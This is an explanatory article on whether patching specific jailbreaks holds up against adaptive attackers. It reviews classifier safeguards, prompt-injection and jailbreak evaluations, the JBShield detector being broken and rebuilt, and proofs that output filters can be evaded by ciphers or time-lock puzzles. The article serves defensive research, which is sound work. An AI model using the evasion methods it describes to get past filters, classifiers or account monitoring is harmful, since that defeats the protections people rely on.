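# Does patching specific jailbreaks fail against adaptive misuse of general-purpose AI?

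## What is a jailbreak, and what does patching one involve?

A jailbreak is a way of using an artificial intelligence (AI) model that gets past its developer's measures against harmful use. The term applies mainly to general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Much of what these systems can do is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Help with chemistry, for example, can be useful to a student or a poisoner. Developers therefore use safeguards, which are all the measures that stop or limit harmful use, from training the model to monitoring accounts. When a jailbreak is discovered, the developer usually patches it by changing a safeguard so that the method stops working. People intent on misuse can then try something else. It is hard to say how much a series of patches achieves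 against them, partly because "patching fails" can mean several things.

*Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of the weaknesses of safety training, formally defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P, which a developer has trained the model to refuse, by submitting a modified prompt P′. The attacker can chat with the model but cannot see its parameters or training data. The definition leaves out the quality of the answer, which matters a good deal for misuse because an on-topic answer can still be vague or wrong. Later studies often compare the jailbroken answer with what the same model produces without safeguards.

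### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's own servers) how to obtain a restricted chemical. One safeguard, refusal training, is already in place. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers and refusals, and on ratings of its answers by people or other models, until it tends to decline such requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that this training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capabilities in place. The model could still produce the answer, although training has made that unlikely.

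An input classifier, a separate model that judges whether a request is harmful, checks the question first and can block it. If the request passes, the main model begins to write, and an output classifier scores the answer as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design of this type from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. After each token (a word or a piece of one), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set threshold. Each classifier can catch attacks that the other misses. A disguised request may get past the input classifier, but the answer still contains the harmful material, which the output classifier can detect. The input classifier blocks requests that try to get the answer in disguised form.

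Monitoring happens after the exchange. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that run offline, where the developer can use slower and stronger models because no user is waiting for a reply. These classifiers can reveal a jailbreak that is already in circulation. Monitoring lets the developer act against the user as well as the message. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide from the GPT-4 era, Clifford gives the example of a user who repeatedly triggers the input filter and then receives a warning, reduced access or a ban. Monitoring depends on records, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company keeps customers' data for 30 days with that model because it needs to research and mitigate jailbreaks.

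A jailbreak can act at any of these points. It may get the trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse, lower the score that a classifier gives to a request or an answer, or spread the activity over several accounts so that monitoring misses the pattern. Sometimes the weakness is in how the safeguards are implemented. Sharma and colleagues at first thought one report from their testers showed a serious jailbreak, then traced it to an implementation error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

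Defence in depth means using several safeguards together, so that one failure is not enough for misuse. For example, if the input classifier, the model's own refusal and the output classifier each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were independent, one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But attackers look for wording that all three miss, so the real rate can be much higher.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

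Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts them by the kind of blocked request they get past the company's classifier. As a precaution, Anthropic sets the classifier to block some requests that are probably innocent, and it calls these mostly harmless requests the safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in this margin or, sometimes, ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole range of them.

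A "universal" jailbreak is usually universal within a field. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably bypasses the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and yields detailed, specific harmful information. They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because of uplift, which is what a model adds to what a misuser could already do without it. A person without training who wants to build a weapon needs help with many separate steps and cannot check whether the advice is right. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, such a person would need to make dozens of queries over weeks or months. A jailbreak that extracts one answer would help them little, so when Anthropic activated these protections, it said they were not aimed at stopping non-universal jailbreaks.

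The argument holds only to the extent that the harm takes many steps, because a narrow jailbreak is enough when an attacker needs just one good answer. Anthropic concedes in the safeguards report that its protection is lower against threats that need only a little guidance. Similarly, breadth raises the score on its draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, but Anthropic reserves the right to grade a narrow technique more severely if a single output is dangerous enough, such as one that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

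### Four kinds of patch

Patching begins when a developer learns of a jailbreak. Developers find out from their own monitoring, from outsiders rewarded for reporting jailbreaks, from firms that watch forums and black markets, and from red-teaming, the authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic has said that American and British government testers found blind spots in its filters, and that it then changed the filters. A developer's response can range from very small to very broad.

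The smallest patch blocks a known string. The developer adds the wording of the attack, or a pattern that matches it, to a filter that rejects any text containing it. The Frontier Model Forum credits pattern matching of this sort with speed and consistent results, and warns that it misses anything that depends on context. A string block leaves the underlying weakness exactly where it was: the same trick in other words still works, because nothing about the model or its classifiers has changed. Early ChatGPT users shared ready-made prompts that cast the model as an unrestricted character, and AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) recalls that OpenAI, the chatbot's developer, patched many of these while new variants kept emerging. (Not all of those patches need have been string blocks.)

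Retraining the model on examples can protect against a wider range of attacks. The developer collects attacks that succeeded, pairs each with the response the model should have given, and trains on the pairs. Because training adjusts parameters that the model uses for all its inputs, the effect can spread to attacks that are similar but not identical to the examples. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "baseline defense" that may not address certain novel attacks. Retraining also leaves the harmful capability in the model, and a later round of training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the protection. Too much retraining of this kind makes the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

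A classifier update retrains the filter around the main model and leaves the model itself unchanged. The developer first has a language model write many variants of the reported attack, so that the filter learns to block more than that one attack. Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise, which it divided by date. Training on variants of the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the rate of false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced biology questions. The later prompts were not copies of the earlier ones, but the people who wrote them had finished before the new classifier existed, so none of them was trying to get round it. This kind of update does nothing against attacks of a different family, and Anthropic expects some future methods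 to circumvent such measures entirely.

The broadest patch changes the rule for what the system blocks. Sharma and colleagues keep that rule in a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted categories that a language model uses to generate the classifier's training examples. To move the boundary, developers edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI has released a classifier that reasons directly from a written policy, but its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* cautions that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better. The rule can also vary by user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra with a refusal boundary that it can make more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk.

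A wider rule can stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet, if they seek something the rule covers. It cannot stop a request the rule permits, whatever the user intends, and the classifier can still misapply the rule. A wider rule can also block legitimate requests, so developers sometimes narrow rules again. For example, Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that it would trigger on far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

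In practice, the four kinds of patch overlap. After the reported bypass that led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to block both the technique and the behaviour in the report, and routine coding requests triggered it more often as a result. All four kinds depend on the developer controlling the system. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and Clifford notes that changing a few lines of code is often enough to switch off its filters.

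### Why a patch to a model is not like a patch to software

The word "patch" comes from software, and the comparison is misleading in one respect. Suppose a program crashes because it never checks the length of what a user types. Once a programmer adds the check, the program rejects every over-long input, including those nobody has tried, and another programmer can confirm this by reading the new line.

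A learned classifier computes a score s(x) for each text x and blocks the text when the score exceeds a threshold t. Training fits the function s to examples labelled harmful or harmless. To update the classifier, the developer adds examples that resemble the attack and fits s again. This raises the scores of similar texts, but it also shifts other scores by amounts that the developer can measure only by testing. Some versions of the attack may still score below t, and some harmless requests that used to score just below t now score above it. The developer can also lower t, which makes the classifier miss fewer attacks but block more harmless requests. Refusal training has no explicit threshold, but it also changes tendencies that hold for most inputs, not all.

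Anthropic says that all software has vulnerabilities, but that they are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Software patches can also be incomplete, and a string block, which is ordinary code, blocks exactly what it specifies but covers almost nothing. A fix to a learned safeguard may also not last, because each new model comes out of a new round of training that may not preserve what the previous one learned. OpenAI tests Astra again on jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, which is a sensible precaution against this.

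### How testers measure a patch

Nobody can tell from the code exactly which requests a statistical safeguard will block, so it has to be tested. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of target requests, for which the safeguard fails. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts at ten forbidden questions and succeeds twice on each question, the attack success rate is 2% by attempts but 100% by questions. A system that blocked every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that are blocked.

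The choice of attacker matters as much as the method of counting. A static test runs a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) object that developers of defences commonly reuse prompts that worked on an earlier model, or run generic attack programs with little computing power, and that neither shows how a defence fares against a person who has studied it. Patches are especially likely to score misleadingly well on such tests. If the developer trained the model on the listed attacks or similar ones, a near-zero attack success rate shows little more than that the patch works on those attacks.

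Nasr and colleagues assume, as is customary in computer security, an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They say explicitly that they want to learn whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. A safeguard that takes an expert a week to break fails by this standard, but it may still deter most of the many misusers who have neither the skill nor the patience of a professional.

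### Three meanings of "fails"

The strongest claim is that patches give no protection. Anthropic's experiment, which found a twentyfold reduction on later attacks, is sound and counts heavily against this claim. To defend the claim, one would have to show that real attackers switch methods with almost no effort, so that blocking their old methods doesn't limit what they can do now. Static tests cannot settle whether that is true, because it depends on how attackers behave.

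A second claim is that patches never add up to lasting security. A long record of broken defences suggests this but cannot prove it. Better evidence would be whether each new jailbreak takes more skill and time to find than the last. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected its system to grow more robust with repeated fixes, because defending against one category of jailbreak can also help against novel ones. In the same report, it left open whether attackers or defenders would adapt better. By June 2026 the company was saying that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model. If lasting security means perfect security, at least one major developer has given up on it, and the remaining dispute is whether attacks can be made difficult enough to deter most people.

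The mildest claim is that patches are not enough on their own, and developers say this too. Anthropic describes each of Fable 5's safety mechanisms as imperfect alone, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that its members typically use several layers. Useful evidence for this claim compares a patched safeguard tested by itself with the same safeguard tested inside a full system, but results from the two kinds of test are easy to confuse. When the UK's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's defences against biological misuse, OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so that the testers could probe the parts one at a time. An attack that succeeds under those conditions shows that one part is weak, but not that the attack would also have got past the other classifiers, the monitoring and an account ban.

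## Do defences built from known attacks survive an attacker who adapts?

In most published tests, defences built from known attacks fail once the attacker adapts. The developers of a defence typically report that it stops nearly every attack on a fixed list. Other researchers then study the defence and find many inputs that it misses. The same thing happened with image classifiers years before jailbreaks existed, and the image problem is simple enough to show why testing against a fixed list is misleading.

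### The precedent of image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier mislabels it. If f is the classifier, x an image with correct label y, and ε a limit on how much any pixel may change, the attacker looks for an image x′ within ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ y. Attackers usually find x′ by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error.

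In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them stopped the standard attacks by making the gradient useless, but the adversarial images still existed. The researchers estimated the gradient in other ways and broke six of these defences completely and one partly. Adversarial training, one defence that survived, computes new attacks against the classifier throughout training. It still labelled 47% of attacked images correctly, and the experiments did not contradict its developers' claims.

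Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all did so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, almost all of which had been tested this way. The original testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Existing techniques were enough to break the defences, but no single attack would have worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues considered the ideas behind the defences unproven rather than worthless.

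Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a claim of security, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider even the defence of image classifiers largely unsolved and expect language models to be harder to defend. A harmful answer is harder to define precisely than a wrong label, and an attacker can type anything, whereas an image attacker may only make small changes to pixels. The record with images is a good reason to distrust a near-zero attack success rate reported by the people who built the defence, though it does not prove that defences for language models must fail.

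### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicted that outsiders would rarely retest language-model defences in this way, because the computing costs too much. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve defences this way.

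Only two of the twelve mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The other ten target prompt injection, in which someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads for them, such as an email or a web page. The two problems are still closely related, since in both an attacker searches for text that gets past a learned safeguard.

The researchers used human attackers and three kinds of automated attack. In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes inputs, scores how the defended system responds, and uses the most promising inputs to propose better ones. The first kind follows gradients, as in the image work. The second trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that come closer to success. The third is a search in which one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another grades them, with a limit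 of 800 queries per target.

The attacker's level of access varied with the attack. At the highest level, the attacker could inspect the model's parameters and internal states. At the next, the attacker saw the probabilities the model gave to possible outputs, and at the lowest, only the finished text. When the search attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score, which a developer could withhold from real users.

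Nasr and colleagues deliberately used a large computing budget so that a defence would not look strong only because the tester was weak. They follow the convention of assuming a well-informed attacker with ample resources, which goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military cryptography. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than any existing technology can supply, so they do not count a defence as secure in that sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

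### From near zero to over 90%

Prompting defences add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks untrusted material to help the model distinguish it from the user's instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material so that the model still follows it. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does simulated office and travel tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert it. The benchmark's fixed attack had a success rate as low as 1%, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

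That headline comparison varies a good deal between models. For each of three models, the table gives the success rate of the fixed attack, then that of the search. MetaSecAlign is an open-weight model that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
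| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which let through only 5% of the fixed attacks with no added defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against the fixed attack. The problem with static tests is clearest in the GPT-5 Mini column. The fixed attack never worked on that model, so a tester could have recorded a perfect score with any defence or none.

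A static test can expose a bad defence, but passing one shows much less. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses publicly circulating prompts because a defence that fails against them does not need to be tested against a more skilled attacker.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness to an undefended model. Their GPT-5 Mini results do not fully support this, because Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. They believe a bigger search budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they did not test this. A third prompting defence, RPO, adds a passage that its developers optimised against earlier jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, reinforcement learning got past RPO 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

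The training defences most resemble an ordinary patch, because their developers collected or generated attacks and trained the model to resist them. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. It also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, a defence meant to keep the model from obeying text inside the data it processes. Nasr and colleagues conclude, as the image researchers did, that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise to new ones. They make an exception for training that searches for new attacks as it goes, the method behind the 47% result on images, but even that protects only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

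This is consistent with the twentyfold reduction in Anthropic's experiment, because nobody there was attacking the retrained classifier itself. Retraining can generalise well to attacks written without the retrained classifier in mind, but badly to attacks tailored to it.

Filters did somewhat better. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search had a 71% success rate against PIGuard and 90% or more against the other three filters. But the model completed only 39% of the benchmark's legitimate tasks with either PIGuard or Protect AI, compared with 74% without a filter. Making PIGuard less strict so that it is usable might reduce its advantage over the other filters. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a wider defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

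The last family of defences depends on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret phrase to repeat and treats failure as a sign that the input has hijacked it. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different, harmless request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions, since those actions must have come from the planted text. Reinforcement learning got past Data Sentinel in every case. In one comparison, the search beat MELON 95% of the time with a full description of the defence and 76% of the time without one, so secrecy helped, but not very much.

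Nasr and colleagues tested defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text, so their results do not show that every possible defence fails. They left out designs in which the assistant commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted material, because planted text cannot change such a plan and the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. They note that these designs suit only some tasks and make the assistant less useful.

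### Five hundred people and a text box

More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and between them beat all 40 challenges, which covered ten models and five defences. They typed their attempts into a text box and watched the assistant's actions in real time. Nasr and colleagues did not tell them which defence, if any, was running.

The search attack and the contest overlapped on 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded on each of them, while the search succeeded on 69%. Of the three people who tried every scenario, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The contestants' combined 100% is the right figure for a developer who expects a working method to spread, but it overstates what one would-be misuser could do alone.

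Success rates per submission were much lower. On one task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without a defence, and 0.4% with MELON. On another task, 9.3% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without PromptGuard, and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Contestants earned more for shorter attacks, so they had reason to keep resubmitting shortened versions of attacks that had already worked, which makes any comparison of rates less reliable.

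### Breakable by whom, and at what cost?

Many misusers have less skill and computing power than attackers had in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, so a 95% success rate in those tests does not mean that 95% of misusers would succeed. Even so, the search seldom needed all the queries it was allowed. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The contestants had no special access.

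Automation may also reduce the skill an attacker needs. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published image defences by reading the papers and code. The best agent, using models from early 2025, broke 21% of the real implementations.

The tests mostly lack a developer who is watching for attacks. A hundred failed attacks on a hosted model leave a hundred records, and a monitoring system might connect them and close the account. Nasr and colleagues tested most defences one at a time, although they also combined a trained model, MetaSecAlign, with an outside defence, PIGuard. The search attack succeeded against that combination 64% of the time, slightly less often than against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also report that their attacks got past several guardrails at once. None of these tests covered a full system in which classifiers,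 monitoring and account bans support one another.

Later tests by other researchers also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, but by a smaller margin. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which ran these tests on one small model, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had looked strong in static tests. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the adaptive tests used 40 cases picked out as vulnerable, while the static tests used 420. If anything, picking vulnerable cases should have widened the gap. The gap evidently depends on how hard the attacker works, so any single adaptive figure is a lower bound on what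 a better attacker could do.

An adaptive attack can succeed less often than a static one. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports this mainly for weak defences, where blunt static attacks work better than subtle adaptive ones. A real attacker would try both and keep whichever worked.

One defence held against a persistent automated attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, most of them meant to stop a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a check of the output in ordinary application code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This success does not transfer easily to jailbreaks, because code can search for a secret the developer knows in advance but cannot list every way of explaining how to make a poison.

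### Why a small failure rate can be a large one

Developers often quote the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the chance that at least one does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success and the attacker makes n = 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If a patch cuts p to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 26%, and the attacker needs roughly 3,000 attempts to get back to 95%. In this simple model, cutting the success rate tenfold means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That may deter someone typing prompts by hand, but it will do little to stop an attacker who automates them.

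Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that attacks work 2% of the time on half of all harmful requests and never work on the other half. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of 300 attempts at a randomly chosen request succeeds is only about 50%, because repeated attempts don't help with the half that never works. Resending the same failed message also helps less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because p rises as they learn.

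The developer can also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, banning an account after 20 attempts leaves the attacker an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can open 15 accounts still gets 300 attempts, unless the developer links the accounts or patches the method in the meantime.

The search results look more like the uneven case than the independent one. Nasr and colleagues found that progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, and they suspect several searches from fresh starting points would work better than a single long one. The number of different approaches an attacker can try may matter more to a developer than the number of messages.

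### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

In all twelve of those tests, the defence stayed fixed while the attack improved. Patching lets the defender respond, and JBShield, a jailbreak detector from 2025, is an example of what a response can achieve. It reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It scores how closely the activations resemble those of harmful requests and how closely they resemble those of known jailbreaks, and it flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% on the open-weight model Llama 3 8B, even against an attack they had modified to target the two scores.

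JBShield raises an alarm only when its harmfulness score and its jailbreak score are both above their thresholds. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) gave an attacker full access to the model and the detector. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield caught nearly everything. When the attack also tried to push the harmfulness score below its threshold, success rose to 46.2% on average across five settings, and to 53.4% in the setting where it worked best. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold every time, but that alone did not trigger an alarm.

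These rates cover only the requests for which the attack produced a candidate prompt, which was 88 out of 100 in the best setting. Measured over all 100 requests, the 53.4% rate drops to 47%.

Derya and Sunar first tried a simple repair, recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples. They ran the attack afresh against each version, and it still succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time. The weakness was in the two-part rule, which the new examples did not change.

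They then built a different detector, which needs no examples of jailbreaks. It takes measurements at three layers of the model and five positions in the text, giving 15 numbers for each prompt, and compares them with the typical profiles of plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests. It flags a prompt that resembles neither kind, meaning that its distance to the nearer profile exceeds a threshold. A plainly harmful request gets past this test, but the model's own training should make it refuse. With the threshold set for about 5% false positives, the detector caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. At 1% false positives, it caught 81%.

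Finally, they attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. The attacker's two aims now conflict, because the changes that stop the model refusing also make the prompt look less like a harmless one. Most attempts ran to or near the limit of 600 steps, while the successful ones took 181 on average. Extra steps would probably have helped little with the remaining requests, so the formula for independent attempts would again exaggerate the attacker's chances.

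The rebuilt detector is encouraging evidence that a redesign can make attacks harder, but that evidence comes from one model and from the people who built the defence. JBShield's developers were in the same position when they reported 0%. Derya and Sunar also found that their detector does worse than JBShield against some older jailbreaks. It caught 58% of the prompts from one method that produces natural-sounding text and 72% from another, compared with 77% and 97% for JBShield. The comparison favours JBShield somewhat, because it was given examples of each method and set up for the one being tested. A missed prompt also does not always produce a harmful answer. But an attacker who found the new detector difficult could use the older methods, which are public and got past it far more often in these tests than the attack designed to beat it.

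## Why does blocking one attack leave others open?

A learned safeguard can stop a new attack and miss an older one, as Derya and Sunar's detector did, because it responds to features of the text and different attacks have different features. An attacker can easily change those features without changing the meaning. Suppose a request has ten places where the writer can choose among five phrases that mean roughly the same thing. That gives 5¹⁰ versions, almost ten million, before anyone changes the order of the sentences or the story around them. A developer who trains a classifier on a thousand of these versions is relying on it to treat the rest the same way.

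One wording can also have several meanings. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the example of a request to show how people break the encryption banks use. A historian, a student of cryptography and a thief could all type that sentence, so a patch that blocks it for the thief also blocks it for the other two.

### Where refusal training falls short

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use, one of which is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a large, varied body of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual form but fail to refuse it, because none of the refusal examples resembled it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training on limited data tends to fit the patterns in that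 data too closely. Patching by retraining adds examples to the smaller set, which extends refusal to similar requests but may do little for others. A new ability, such as reading images, can also create a gap that no earlier patch was meant to cover.

The other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and they penalise it for refusing harmless ones. An attacker can exploit this by surrounding a harmful request with instructions that look harmless on their own but make a refusal less likely. A developer can train the model to refuse in that one situation, but its general tendency to help remains because users want it.

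Both explanations are plausible and fit the test results well, but neither predicts which attack will work next. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are not understood well enough.

### The Purple Problem

A jailbreak can succeed because the developer defined harm badly, or because the system failed to enforce a good definition. Most tests do not distinguish between these causes. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) separates them by using an unambiguous definition, under which an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise.

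Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 3,552 questions likely to draw out the word "purple" and kept 285 for testing. Without a defence, three small open-weight models avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of the test questions. The researchers then trained the models on pairs of answers to prefer the one without "purple", and all three avoided it on every test question.

The attacker in this experiment could see the model's parameters. An automated search looked for strings of text that would make the trained models say "purple" when added to a question, and with these strings the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues responded much as a developer would, by adding ten of the strings to the training data. The retrained models almost perfectly resisted ten new strings that the search had found against the previous version. But when the search ran again on the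 retrained models, it found strings that left them avoiding the word only between 0% and 8.7% of the time.

Retraining did make the search harder. On one of the models, it took about 100 steps before any defence, 500 after the first round of training and 2,300 after the second. A computer ran the search, so even this large increase added little human work.

Defences that act on the question did no better. Kim and colleagues tried rewording each question, showing the model examples of refusals, and rejecting text that looked unnatural. They added each defence to the trained models and adapted the attack to it. The models then avoided the word between 0% and 37.5% of the time, depending on the model and the defence.

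A program that withholds any answer containing the word "purple" would perfectly enforce a rule against saying it. Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to a benchmark for toxic language, using the benchmark's own scoring tool as the filter. The measured toxicity of five models fell from between 32% and 92% to zero, and their scores on ordinary reading questions did not change. Toxicity had to fall to zero because the same tool did the filtering and the scoring, and Kim and colleagues use the result to show how little such a score means. When they instead filtered with the classifier that HarmBench uses to grade answers, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to the reading questions, because the definition it enforced was bad.

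The experiment shows that training can fail to enforce even a rule as simple as not writing "purple", so better definitions of harm would not be enough to make refusal training secure. But it may exaggerate how easily real safeguards fail, because the attacker needed only one word, whereas a useful answer about making a weapon has to be right in many details. Even a perfect search for the word can be evaded, because "purple" spelled backwards would pass and any reader could recover it.

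### Can a filter judge meaning?

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) formally prove this weakness. They consider a filter that has access only to the model's output and must classify its meaning as acceptable or not. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user specifies, such as a cipher, and that encrypted harmful text is still harmful if the user can decode it.

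For any innocent text y and harmful text x within the model's length limit, some reversible transformation turns x into y. A filter given y cannot distinguish an innocent answer from a disguised copy of x, because it has no information about which transformations the user can reverse. To guarantee that it stops every harmful text, the filter would have to block every output. The set of outputs it can safely allow must therefore be either empty or the set of all possible outputs.

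The proof is valid for a filter that sees only the model's output. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not apply to a filter that also sees the user's input, where an instruction to disguise the answer might be visible. To choose a transformation that turns a particular harmful text into a particular innocent sentence, the attacker would also usually have to know the harmful text already. An ordinary cipher avoids that difficulty, but its output tends to look like gibberish, which a filter can block with some false positives.

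In 2023, the assumption that a model could reliably carry out complicated transformations was also doubtful, because language models made too many mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues expected that giving models tools to run code would remove much of this obstacle. This theoretical problem can therefore become more of a practical one as models become more capable.

Glukhov and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Some programs behave harmfully and others don't, so no filter can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, as the researchers acknowledge. It also doesn't rule out a filter that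 is right about most of the programs people actually request, just as antivirus software catches a good deal of malware despite the same theoretical limit.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) examine a different limit, the time a filter has to check a prompt. Developers want a filter to be faster and cheaper to run than the model it protects. Ball and colleagues show how an attacker could exploit that difference with a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but slow to open, because it hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation.

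Suppose an attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and follow the request, while a much faster filter cannot detect the request. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts for which this happens. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally consider plausible but have not proved.

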